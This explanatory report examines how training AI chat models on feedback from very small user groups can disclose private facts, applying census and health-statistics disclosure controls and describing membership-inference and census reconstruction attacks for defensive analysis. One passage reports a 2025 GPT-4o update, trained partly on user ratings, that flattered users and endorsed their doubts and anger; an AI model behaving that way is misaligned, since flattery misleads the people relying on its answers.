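# Disclosure risks from training on feedback drawn from very small user populations

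## How user feedback becomes training data, and what disclosure means

Developers of AI chat services train their models partly on feedback data, meaning the ratings, comparisons, corrections and conversations that users supply. Most of it comes from very large groups, where one person's contribution is hard to pick out. Some comes from small populations, where a fact about the group, or an unusual record in it, can point to a person. These may include the speakers of a minority language, patients with a rare disease or the staff of one office. If a developer trains a model on what forty people wrote and then gives the public access to it, someone who questions the model may learn something confidential about one of the forty. Statisticians call this a disclosure.

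Statistical agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did. A census office has to publish figures for villages and rare occupations without exposing the individuals in them, and agencies do this mainly with minimum counts, aggregation and noise. They designed these tools for tables, and how much of the protection carries over to a trained model depends on how users' words get into it.

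### What a chat service collects

The most familiar feedback signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating under an answer. Services also show users two answers side by side and ask which they prefer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitors both signals when it tests a new model on a small share of its users. Users also type corrections into the chat, and trained reviewers write others afterwards. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

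Users give other signals without deciding to give feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions the time someone spends on a page, a closed tab and a repeated question. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns users' reactions into training signals. Cursor tracks, among other things, whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user follows up with a complaint.

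### One rating's path through training

Suppose forty patients with the same rare disease use an assistant. The developer trains the model on their feedback and later releases it to everyone. Only one of the patients is a ferry pilot. She asks whether she can stop a certain drug before a pregnancy, gets a vague answer, presses the thumbs-down and types in what her consultant told her.

Training starts from a base model, which can only continue a text. When Lambert gives one the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the name and then runs on into scraps of web pages, while a finished model stops after two sentences. The first step towards a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here a set of questions with good answers. Developers adjust the model so that it better predicts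 each token (a word or a piece of one) in the good answers. If a reviewer tidies the pilot's correction into a good answer and adds it to the set, her question becomes training text, and training pushes the model towards the wording of her consultant's advice.

The same exchange can serve again in the next step, when the developer builds a reward model, a model that scores answers after training on human preferences. For this the developer needs pairs, such as the vague answer the pilot rejected and the corrected one. The usual method, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

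P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A thumbs-down on one response doesn't compare it with another, so a developer who wants to use that feedback has to treat it as a separate kind of signal.

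The next step is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the chat model a prompt, which could be the pilot's own question, has it write several answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The pilot's words play a smaller part here because the model writes the text that training reinforces, and her opinion affects only the score. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model on the pairs themselves. This method, called direct preference learning, puts the wording she preferred back into the model's training. Which of these steps causes the most memorization (a model's ability to reproduce a training example because that example was in its training data) has to be determined by experiment.

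User ratings can change how a widely used model behaves. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company had changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Any effect they had came from a great many ratings combined, and one person's rating probably has little effect among so many.

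When fewer people give feedback, each person's feedback makes up a larger share of the training data. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens for each new version of Cursor's model, which can come out as often as every five hours, and they report that the signal is noisy enough to need large batches. They are also exploring ways to tailor the model to specific organizations, and the feedback for such a version would come only from one firm's programmers.

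### When developers train on chats, and how long they keep them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each let consumers refuse training, and each treats a rating as an exception to the refusal. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans share their chats for training until they switch the setting off. After that, under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may still send the entire conversation into training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in August 2025 that consumers would have to choose whether to allow training if they wanted to go on using Claude. Whatever they choose, a thumb leads the company to store the whole conversation, and it may train on it, under the terms of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

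If users turn off Google's "Keep activity" setting, Google doesn't train on their chats unless they send feedback. When they do, it collects the exchange they rated and the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads and material from connected apps.

The exception can also apply to business accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, but Anthropic may train on a business user's chats once that user has rated an answer or reported a bug. If those chats describe a dispute within a team, one employee's feedback could put it into the training data.

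Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call this practice deceptive because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides every other privacy setting. The developers can reply that they publish the rule in plain words, but few people read help pages before clicking a feedback button. Members of small populations may give feedback more often than most users, since a general-purpose model probably serves them worse.

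Data retention periods differ a good deal. The table below draws on OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice, as they stood in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a rating | No separate term in the privacy policy | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Other chats, training allowed | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years in training pipelines, in de-identified form | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
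| Other chats, training refused | The same; temporary chats, up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | 72 hours |
| What deletion does not reach | Copies that OpenAI has already de-identified for training | Models that Anthropic has trained or is training | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years |

Mireshghallah and Li gave ten years for rated conversations at Anthropic; the company's term is now five.

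All three developers try to separate the text from the person. OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training sets, Anthropic cuts the link between a rating and the user's email address, and Google disconnects chats from the account before outside reviewers see them. These steps do little to protect the ferry pilot, since a story about her identifies her without a name or an address. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that automatic cleaning catches only a tiny part of the private information in text, most of which has no fixed format. Filters have probably improved since 2022, but a filter that processes one chat at a time cannot detect how many of the patients are ferry pilots.

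### Four kinds of disclosure

*An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (Government Analysis Function, 2026), the UK government's guidance for its statisticians, defines disclosure as someone recognising or learning, through released data, something they did not already know about another person or organisation. This covers several different events, any of which could happen to the forty patients.

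Identity disclosure occurs when someone matches released output to a particular person. Suppose a stranger asks the assistant what patients tend to worry about, and the answer includes an anecdote about a ferry pilot. The stranger doesn't know who she is, but a deckhand who reads the same answer recognizes her immediately, even without looking for her. Statisticians call this spontaneous recognition, and they plan for it as well as for deliberate attempts to identify people.

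Attribute disclosure means learning a new fact about that person. The deckhand may have known for years that the pilot was ill, but learns from the anecdote that she wants a child and has asked about stopping her medicine. This second step usually causes the harm.

Group disclosure can happen without the model reproducing anyone's record. Suppose all forty patients mentioned taking antidepressants. Someone then asks the assistant how people with this disease cope, and it answers that they all take antidepressants. A manager who knows that one employee has the disease learns that the employee takes them too. In a table, the same fact would appear as forty patients in one column and none in the other, and the Government Analysis Function counts zeros among the risky cells for this kind of reason. A forty-first patient who never opened the assistant is exposed as well, so refusing to take part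 could not have protected her.

Membership disclosure reveals only that a person's data is in the training set. That matters little for a general chatbot, but only patients use this assistant, so it amounts to a diagnosis. Brown and colleagues give the same warning about clinical models in general. Membership inference tests whether a given record or person was in a model's training data. For example, an insurer with a letter that an applicant once pasted into the assistant could check whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar letters from elsewhere. An attacker can often run such a test with ordinary queries. Brown and colleagues add that unusual records are the easiest to detect, which raises the risk for a group made up of unusual people.

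They also cite an attack on models trained on clinical notes, in which more than 4 per cent of the generated sentences containing a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true conditions. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because common conditions will match many patients by chance. Chance matches would be much less likely for a rare disease.

Text poses a further problem that columns of figures mostly don't, because people write about each other. In an example from the same paper, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob discusses it with Charlie, so deleting every message Alice wrote, or the whole conversation between her and Bob, leaves her secret in the data. Among forty patients who meet at the same clinic, one person's chats will often describe another's treatment. A rule that protects each contributor, meaning each person who supplied data, can fail to protect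 the people the data is about.

### When others already know who takes part

The Government Analysis Function uses the term "response knowledge" for the position of an intruder who knows that an acquaintance is in a dataset and searches it for more. In a national survey, a neighbour rarely knows whom the interviewers picked, so even a perfect match in the data might be somebody else. In a small community, many people know who took part, because the secretary of the patients' association has the membership list, nurses know who signed up, and patients tell their families.

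A yes-or-no fact that splits a group evenly halves the number of candidates. Finding one person among a million therefore takes about twenty such facts, while finding one among forty takes six, and a short chat about symptoms, children and work can easily contain six. Response knowledge also changes what needs protecting. The nurse already knows who belongs, so she learns nothing from a membership test, but any detail the model reveals could belong to only forty people. The insurer doesn't know who belongs, so membership itself needs protecting.

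### Protections for tables, and a release without a list

A minimum-count rule withholds any figure based on fewer than a set number of contributors. Statisticians call this suppression. Coarsening, or aggregation, reduces published detail by merging groups, rounding or giving ranges. Noise infusion randomly alters data or results so that nobody can recover exact values. Differential privacy, its strictest form, mathematically limits how much one contributor's data can change the probability of any output.

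Chat services already apply some of these protections to the data around a conversation. Before storing a user's location with a chat, Google coarsens it to an area larger than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, which combines aggregation with a minimum count. Google also warns that the chat itself may still mention a place. If a patient types the name of her village, for example, coarsening the stored location no longer hides where she lives.

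These methods work for tables because a table is a fixed list of figures. The agency can inspect each one before publication, along with everything a reader could work out by combining them. The UK guidance gives the example of one table with age bands 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and another with 0 to 5 and 6 to 10. Subtracting the figure for ages 0 to 4 from the figure for ages 0 to 5 isolates the five-year-olds. Using the same bands in every table prevents this.

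Users can ask a model any number of questions and choose which groups to ask about. Someone can ask about patients under forty, then about patients under forty who do not work at sea, and compare the answers. The developer has no list of answers to check in advance and no table cells whose contributors it could count. If the model is updated often, a user can also put the same question to the versions from before and after a small group's feedback was added. Testing helps only against attacks the testers know, and Brown and colleagues point out that attacks improve over time while the model stays the same.

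Models make things up, which offers some protection. A stranger who reads a model's description of a ferry pilot cannot tell whether she exists, although a deckhand who works with her can.

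## Minimum-count rules in published tables

The simplest protection for a table is a minimum-count rule for its cells, the individual boxes that each give a figure such as the number of women aged 25 to 49 who claim housing benefit. If a cell holds one person, anyone who recognizes her can connect her to whatever else the agency publishes about that cell. If it holds two, each can subtract their own figure from the published total and learn the other's. With three people, this works only if two of them pool what they know. The Government Analysis Function therefore uses a minimum of three, and asks UK statisticians to treat counts of 1 and 2 as potentially disclosive for areas up to about the size of an English local authority.

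### How high agencies set the minimum

Many agencies set a minimum above three. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) applies a "10-5 rule" to some census figures, withholding counts below ten and rounding the others to the nearest five. This makes the figures much less accurate. In a comparison released in May 2024, ONS applied the rule to a table of sex, age, country of birth, religion and region built from a public file of the 2011 census. The rule changed over 80 per cent of the counts. In total it altered them about ten times as much as perturbation, a form of noise infusion that adds small random amounts to the counts.

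ONS generally recommends perturbation for this reason, but it sees a case for the 10-5 rule on sensitive subjects such as religion and sexual orientation. A published count of 1 can alarm people even when it is false. When ONS asked "friendly intruders" to look for individuals in its planned census tables, their average confidence in their claims was 74 per cent, although they knew staff had altered the figures. In the United States, where a 2026 order replaced noise with aggregation, minimum counts probably matter more than they did before.

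The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) forbids researchers who use its data to publish any count from 1 to 10. According to ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), the ban extends to counts that a reader could work out. If a researcher reports 200 white patients with diabetes in one table and, in another, that 4 per cent of them have stage III cancer, a reader can multiply the two and get 8. The ban also covers people a study left out. If 2,000 patients met one condition for entry and 1,993 of them met the next, reporting both numbers discloses a group of seven. Zero is allowed, although the older wording in CMS's *Manuscripts & Publications* banned every cell under 11.

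US health-privacy rules set a minimum for the population of an area, regardless of how many records come from it. Hospitals can share patient records freely once they have removed a list of identifiers, which includes most of the postal address. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, they may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Otherwise they must replace the digits with 000. Based on the 2000 census, this applied to 17 three-digit areas.

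Coarse geography makes people harder to single out. According to estimates that HHS cites, year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 per cent of US residents, while a full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. But the floor is based on the number of residents, and an area with 21,000 residents may have only one patient with a rare disease. HHS partly addresses this problem by requiring hospitals to remove anything else that they actually know could identify the patient.

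### Where the number ten comes from

Ritchie (2021), in *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been*, points out that only the minimum of three has a statistical basis. He traces the popularity of ten to 2003, when the secure research laboratory at the UK statistics office dropped its minimum of three. One researcher there already used ten as a personal rule, and a straw poll suggested that other users would accept it. The staff also had simulations, since lost, in which subtracting one table from another rarely exposed anyone once the minimum rose above five or six. Other laboratories then copied the minimum of ten. By 2021 the secure facilities of the UK public sector were using minimums from three to thirty.

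Ritchie tried to supply the missing evidence by testing sixteen minimum counts between 3 and 30 on three real datasets and on artificial populations of 500 to 10,000 people. For each minimum, he made pairs of overlapping tables, such as one of all residents and one of homeowners only, and checked what a reader could recover by comparing them.

Higher minimums reduced the exposure of cells with one or two people. In the comparison of residents with homeowners, for artificial populations of 500, 5 per cent of the pairs of tables exposed no such cell at a minimum of three, 33 per cent at ten and 52 per cent at thirty. For populations of 5,000, the figure was 65 per cent at both three and ten, and 78 per cent at thirty. The choice between three and ten therefore matters most for small populations, though even at ten about two thirds of the pairs for populations of 500 still exposed at least one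 such cell.

The results changed when Ritchie counted any recovered figure below the agency's minimum as a failure. In a real dataset of 686 records on charities, a reader could recover no withheld figures at minimums of three to six, but could recover them in 80 per cent of rows at ten and in every row at thirteen. A higher minimum makes the agency withhold more cells. When it withholds only one cell in a row, a reader can work out the figure from a row total in another table. None of the recovered figures was 1 or 2, so the failure is less serious than it sounds, and an agency concerned only with those counts can ignore it. Ritchie found no minimum at which the risk dropped sharply, and no evidence that ten is better or worse than any other number.

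Ritchie also found a risk that checkers are likely to overlook. Suppose a statistician reports that 92 per cent of the 12 rural residents in some age band are white. The group passes a minimum count of ten, but 92 per cent of 12 must be 11 people, so exactly one is not white. Ritchie proposes requiring authors to publish the smaller share, where a checker will see it.

### When one contributor supplies most of a total

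Many official tables give sums, such as the turnover of all the firms in a region, and for these the number of contributors can misrepresent the disclosure risk. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide linked to the disclosure-control program τ-ARGUS, describes a region with 51 mining companies, one of which accounts for 99 per cent of the turnover. The region would satisfy any of the minimums above, but the published total would reveal that company's turnover almost exactly to competitors, who know which company it is.

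Statisticians catch such cases with a dominance rule, under which a total is unsafe if the n largest contributions make up more than k per cent of it. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service required each respondent's share of a published total to be below 60 per cent, according to a 2005 survey by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*.

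A dominance rule that considers only the largest contributor can miss a disclosure risk, as an example in sdcTools shows. Company A contributes 50,000 to a total of 100,000, company B 49,000 and some small firms the remaining 1,000. The total passes a 90 per cent limit because the largest share is only 50 per cent. But B can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that A's figure is at most 51,000, which is only 2 per cent too high.

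The p-percent rule closes the gap. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the small firms' combined contribution, which is the only source of uncertainty in B's estimate of A. Here it is 1,000, and with p set at 10 the right side is 5,000, so the agency withholds the total. sdcTools recommends this rule over dominance rules and says agencies must keep p secret, because a reader could use it to make an estimate more precise.

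All these rules fail if the agency counts the wrong thing. One company's regional branches may appear as the three largest contributors to a national total, so the agency must combine their records before applying any test. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which collects data on international investment for the US government, did this for every company. The US Census Bureau most often asked for three people from three different households, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a review for the UK's higher education statistics agency, gives the example of a cell with twenty students who all attend one university, where the count is high enough to protect each student but the cell may still expose the university.

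### Subtracting 22 from 23

Suppose the forty patients with the rare disease belong to an association that surveys them and withholds every count below ten. It reports that 23 members have taken antidepressants. It then breaks this figure down by type of work, withholding the count for members who work at sea but printing the count for those who work ashore, which is 22. Since 23 − 22 = 1, one member who works at sea has taken antidepressants. A deckhand on the ferry who knows that the pilot is the only patient who works at sea can infer that the pilot has taken them.

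| Members who have taken antidepressants | True count | After a minimum of ten | After secondary suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work ashore | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Other work ashore | 10 | 10 | withheld |
| All work ashore | 22 | 22 | withheld |
| Work at sea | 1 | withheld | withheld |
| All members | 23 | 23 | 23 |

Statisticians prevent this with secondary suppression, which means withholding other figures that are harmless in themselves so that nobody can calculate the sensitive one. In the last column, a reader can still work out that "other work ashore" and "work at sea" add up to 11, but not what either figure is.

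The deckhand can infer more than other readers, because only one patient works at sea and the hidden count must be 0 or 1. If the association printed its zeros, as CMS allows, a withheld count could not be zero, and the deckhand would know it was 1 despite the secondary suppression. The association therefore has to withhold zeros as well.

Rounding helps less than one might expect, because its protection depends on the exact totals. Under the 10-5 rule, the association would publish 25 and 20 in place of 23 and 22. The 25 could stand for anything from 23 to 27 and the 20 for anything from 18 to 22, so the difference is between 1 and 9. Most readers learn little from that range, but the deckhand learns that the count is at least 1, which is enough to reveal the pilot's secret. If the true totals had been 22 and 21, both would have rounded to 20 and the secret would have been safe.

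ResDAC works through a similar case with 2,690 patients who had a certain procedure, six of them aged 85 or over. Hiding only that count doesn't protect it, because readers can subtract the total of the other age groups, 2,684, from 2,690. The researcher also has to hide the count for a second group of their choice. If that group is the 94 patients aged 80 to 84, readers can still calculate that the two groups total 100 patients, which is what they would learn if the researcher merged the groups.

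Larger tables need more care because both rows and columns give clues to the hidden values. In an sdcTools example, an agency hides a block of four cells that add up to 7 and 3 across the rows and to 6 and 4 down the columns. The bottom-left cell can be at most 3 and the left column must add up to 6, so the top-left cell must be between 3 and 6. An agency must check that such ranges are wide enough, which requires specialized software for big tables.

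An agency cannot check a new table against every table that someone might combine with it. Ritchie notes that for any table there is another that differs from it by one person, and the agency would need to know all past and future publications to be sure that no such table is published. He adds that a difference of one harms nobody until someone notices it and can link it to a person, so an agency may reasonably accept some risk in exchange for useful statistics. That argument is weaker for a small community, because the person who notices the difference is likely to be a neighbour.

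The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a log of releases so that staff can compare each new table with the old ones. De Wolf and Schulte Nordholt (2024), in *Statistical disclosure control and special focus groups*, explain from their experience at the Dutch statistics office that small groups make this harder. Once an agency has published figures on a small group, it may have to hold back detail about larger groups that contain it. For the 2021 census, European countries had to publish figures for one-kilometre squares as well as for municipalities, whose borders cut across the squares. Hiding enough cells to make both sets safe would have destroyed too much information, so the methods recommended for that census add noise.

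### Fourteen people with the same answer

Group disclosure can occur without subtracting one count from another. Suppose 14 members of the association attend the same clinic, and a table by clinic and type of disease shows that all 14 have the inherited form. The count is above ten, and no contributor dominates it, but anyone who knows that a patient goes to that clinic can now tell that her children may be at risk. The Government Analysis Function gives a similar example of a benefits table, in which the zeros beside a count of twelve show that every woman aged 25 to 49 claims housing benefit.

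Privacy researchers call the protection that the 14 patients do have k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k people on the features that could identify them, such as age, sex and postcode. HHS gives an example with four patients aged 15, 21, 36 and 91. If the publisher removes sex, gives ages only as under or over 30, and drops the last digit of the ZIP code, the records form two pairs that match on these features, so the table is 2-anonymous. HHS doesn't prescribe a value of k, because the right one depends on who will receive the data.

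In the HHS example, one of the two younger patients has diabetes and the other has influenza, so a neighbour who finds the right pair still can't tell which of them has which illness. If both had diabetes, the neighbour would know their diagnosis, even though the table would still be 2-anonymous. The 14 patients are exposed in the same way, with k equal to 14.

A further condition, l-diversity, addresses the problem by requiring at least l different values of the sensitive trait within each group of matching people. All 14 patients have the same value, so the clinic's table fails for any l above 1. The simplest form of the condition can be met with little gain in protection. If 13 of the 14 had the inherited form, the group would have two values, but guessing that any one patient had it would still be right 93 per cent of the time. Stricter versions limit how common the most frequent value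 may be. The association could meet them by combining the clinic's figures with those of other clinics, but doctors would lose whatever they might have learned about that clinic.

### Asking contributors to give up protection

An agency can sometimes publish a risky figure because the people it exposes have agreed. The US National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) often has such figures, since a county may have only one farm that grows a certain crop. According to its *Confidentiality Pledge*, NASS normally combines that farm's data with data from other counties and publishes only the total. It publishes data that would identify a farm only with the farmer's written permission.

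At the time the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology described such waivers, everyone at risk had to agree to them, anyone could withdraw, and the agreements came up for renewal every five years. NASS allowed waivers in its regular crop and livestock estimates if they served the industry's interests, but not in the census of agriculture.

Everyone at risk has to agree before the total can be published. Suppose, with the same total of 100,000, that company A, with 50,000, signs a waiver but company B, with 49,000, does not. The agency must still protect B, but A can subtract its own 50,000 from the total and learn that B's figure is at most 50,000, again about 2 per cent above the true value. The small firms' 1,000 is less than 10 per cent of B's contribution, so the total remains unsafe until B signs as well.

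A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat service works a little like a waiver, because it can allow training on a conversation that the user had otherwise kept out. But it meets few of the conditions that NASS set. The user clicks once, nobody asks her again five years later, and other people described in the chat have no say. Withdrawal also achieves less than it does for a farmer, who can't recall the old reports when he revokes a waiver but can expect the agency to leave the figure out of the next one. A developer that deletes a conversation still has the models trained on it, and people can go on querying them.

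In European foreign-trade statistics, a company gets special protection only if it asks for it. According to sdcTools, the ordinary rules would have removed a very large part of those detailed tables, and few companies have complained. Consumer chat services that train on conversations until the user objects have a similar default, but a trading company probably understands what published data could reveal much better than a patient does.

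### Counting people in feedback data

A developer can apply parts of these rules before training. The simplest and most useful part is counting people rather than messages, because the number of messages is a poor guide to how many people wrote them. Suppose the assistant has collected 600 rated chats about the rare disease. If the pilot wrote 540 of them, another patient wrote 20, and the other 38 patients wrote 40 between them, the model will learn about the disease mostly from her.

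The group passes a minimum of ten contributors and would also pass a minimum of thirty. The p-percent rule flags it because everyone except the two most active patients supplied 40 chats, less than 10 per cent of the pilot's 540. In a table of turnover, the rule measures how closely a rival can estimate a figure, but for training data it only indicates that one person's life and phrasing fill most of the material. The developer would have to test the model to learn how much of that material it reveals. Limiting the number of chats taken from each person would reduce the imbalance.

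Counting accounts is an imperfect way to count people, because a family may share one account and one person may have two. A rule equivalent to the Census Bureau's three-household minimum would require contributors from several families or clinics, which a chat service usually can't verify and perhaps shouldn't try to.

Ratings without text are the feedback most like a published table. A developer could calculate how often patients prefer short answers to long ones and use the result only if at least ten people had rated answers. But a reward model usually learns from individual comparisons, and in a chat service each person rates answers to their own question, so almost every comparison has one contributor. Requiring ten contributors per comparison would leave the developer with almost nothing to train on.

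### What counts as a cell in free text

An agency defines its table cells, such as age bands, regions and types of work, before it counts anything. Conversations don't come with predefined cells, so the developer has to choose what to count.

One option is to treat the whole group as a single table cell and train on its chats only if enough people contributed. A group of forty patients would pass. This gives some protection, because a stray detail could belong to any of forty people instead of any of four. But a minimum count protects people in a table because the agency publishes only the sum, which doesn't show individual contributions. Training uses each person's exact sentences, and the model may repeat a sentence that only one of them wrote.

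The developer could instead treat each statement as a table cell and keep only those that at least ten patients had written. Almost no sentences would remain, because people rarely use the same words. Removing rare facts, such as "ferry pilot", is more realistic, but the pilot may also mention the early crossing or the night fog kept her from docking, which could reveal her job. In k-anonymity's terms, almost any detail in a chat could help identify its writer, so nearly every chat matches only one person. Making ten chats look alike would mean rewriting them as a general statement, such as "patients ask about stopping the drug before a pregnancy". Some developers set minimum counts for summaries of chats, mainly to study how people use their services.

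A minimum count can fail to protect a fact that everyone in a small group shares. If all 14 patients tell the assistant that they have the inherited form, the fact passes a ten-contributor minimum and the developer keeps it. The model is then more likely to learn it because 14 people repeated it.

HHS has dealt with free text in doctors' notes for years, and its rules apply to identifiers anywhere in a record. A hospital must remove a statement that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. It may keep the words "Newark, NJ" on their own, because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor's office or the scene of a car accident. HHS also warns that a doctor's account of a patient's history and way of life may be enough to identify the patient, and the ferry pilot's chats pose the same problem.

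Population floors are easier to apply, since a developer may know roughly how many people speak a language or have a disease. A floor of 20,000 people would keep the forty patients' chats out of training, so the model could not reveal anything learned from them. But de Wolf and Schulte Nordholt describe a drawback of such protection in official statistics, where small groups need the strictest protection and lose the most information to it. Here, the assistant would keep giving the patients vague answers about their disease, however often they corrected it.

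## The United States census: reconstruction in 2010 and noise in 2020

Every ten years the US Census Bureau counts everyone in the country and records, among other things, each person's sex, age, race and ethnicity. The law requires it to keep the answers confidential and to give the states figures for drawing voting districts. States assemble districts from census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau maps, and some blocks have a single resident. The Bureau protected its block tables by suppressing data in 1980, swapping household records between places from 1990 to 2010, and adding noise in 2020. Its researchers also attacked the 2010 tables, so the public can see how well these methods protect people in very small groups.

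### Swapping households

The 1980 rules left gaps in the figures that the states needed. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, applied an adapted version of those rules to the 2010 data and found that they would have withheld up to 87.7 per cent of the block tables for redistricting. Readers could still have worked out some hidden counts by subtraction, because the adapted rules included no secondary suppression.

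The Bureau used record swapping for the next three censuses. Before making any tables, it chose some households, especially ones unlike any other in their area, and exchanged their locations with those of similar households elsewhere. Suppose the only Korean couple in a block swaps recorded locations with a white couple in the next county. Both blocks keep the right number of residents, and a neighbour who finds a Korean couple in a table can't be sure that the couple really lives there. The Bureau could not reveal how many households it swapped, because an attacker could use that number to judge how far to trust a match.

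Swapping changed the smallest blocks most. In 2010, 74 per cent of the records in blocks with fewer than ten people matched the original answers after swapping, compared with 99 per cent in blocks with a thousand or more.

The Bureau also relied on aggregation to protect confidentiality. It published more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 census, almost 500 for each resident, and many described single blocks. It released individual records for only a 10 per cent sample, and those records named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. This stricter treatment of records made sense only if nobody could reconstruct them from the tables.

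### Rebuilding the records

A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident in 2010. One table lists a White resident, another lists a man aged 25 to 29, and a third lists no Hispanic residents. Combining the tables gives a record that no single table contains, of a non-Hispanic White man aged 25 to 29.

Abowd and colleagues did the same for the whole country, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. For one block of 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits all the published counts. It includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is White. A neighbour who knows that a man of 68 lives there therefore learns the race in his census record, unless the Bureau had swapped his household.

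To automate this, the researchers treated the number of people with each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity as an unknown. Each published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, which gives an equation, and standard software can search for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations. Two of the tables together give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age groups in every block, so only race, ethnicity and the exact age within a group remain uncertain.

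Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so any one proves little. Abowd and colleagues tested this by calculating how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the solutions could not differ at all, ignoring differences in exact age within the 38 age groups. Across the country, no other solution could differ in more than 20.1 per cent of records. An attacker can make the same calculation from public data and so identify the blocks whose reconstruction is certain.

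This answers Muralidhar's objection for 70 per cent of the blocks, but those blocks hold less than a third of the population. They average about 22 residents, against 50 for all inhabited blocks. Nationally, 91.9 per cent of the reconstructed records agreed with the confidential answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

### Too many accurate answers

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that answering too many questions about any database too accurately reveals nearly all of it.

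The forty patients from the earlier sections can show why. Suppose their association keeps a list of who takes antidepressants and will report how many people in any subset take them, with an error of at most one. An attacker asks about every subset, then tries possible lists until finding one whose counts are all within one of the association's answers.

Among the patients whom this list wrongly marks as taking the drugs, the true count is zero, so the association's answer for that subset is at most one. The attacker's count can be at most one higher than that answer, so the list wrongly marks at most two patients. By the same argument, it wrongly clears at most two, so at least 36 of the 40 entries are right.

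Asking about every subset of forty people would take about a trillion questions. Dinur and Nissim also showed that reconstructing a large database doesn't take many more random questions than there are people in it, as long as the errors stay well below the square root of the number of people. A publisher who wants to prevent this has to answer fewer questions or give less accurate answers. The theorem assumes reliable counts, which a chatbot rarely gives about its training data.

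### Whether the attack beats guessing

The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, an attacker searches another file that lists names, addresses, sexes and birth dates for someone of the same sex and age in the same block. Abowd and colleagues counted such a match as confirmed if the Bureau's confidential file showed that person in that block with the race and ethnicity in the rebuilt record.

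With commercial files from around 2010, they matched 166 million people, or 57.9 per cent of those in the files, and confirmed 68 million, or 23.9 per cent. So 41.2 per cent of the matches were right. The commercial files often listed people at the wrong address, and even matching them to the confidential answers would have been right only 49.4 per cent of the time. To simulate a better-informed attacker, the team then took identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself. With these they matched 97.0 per cent of people and confirmed 75.5 per cent.

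The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance could explain most of these matches. They invented random people with ages and sexes drawn from the national distribution, and assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78 per cent of the time because that is the average share of residents who give their block's majority answer. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) reports that 41 per cent of these records matched on every feature, compared with 45 per cent in the Bureau's attack.

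The Bureau replied that the comparison was faulty. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, argue that Ruggles and Van Riper had measured the chance of finding someone such as a 50-year-old woman in a random block, so one real woman could count as a match for many invented ones. Abowd and colleagues matched each record only once and applied the same procedure to two ways of guessing. The table gives the results for the better-informed attacker.

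| Share of matches with the right race and ethnicity | Everyone | People who stand out in their block |
|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt from the 2010 tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's answers | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Ruggles and Van Riper are right about the average resident. Guessing the most common answer works because most people resemble their neighbours, and with the commercial files it even beat the attack, by 45.9 per cent to 41.2 per cent.

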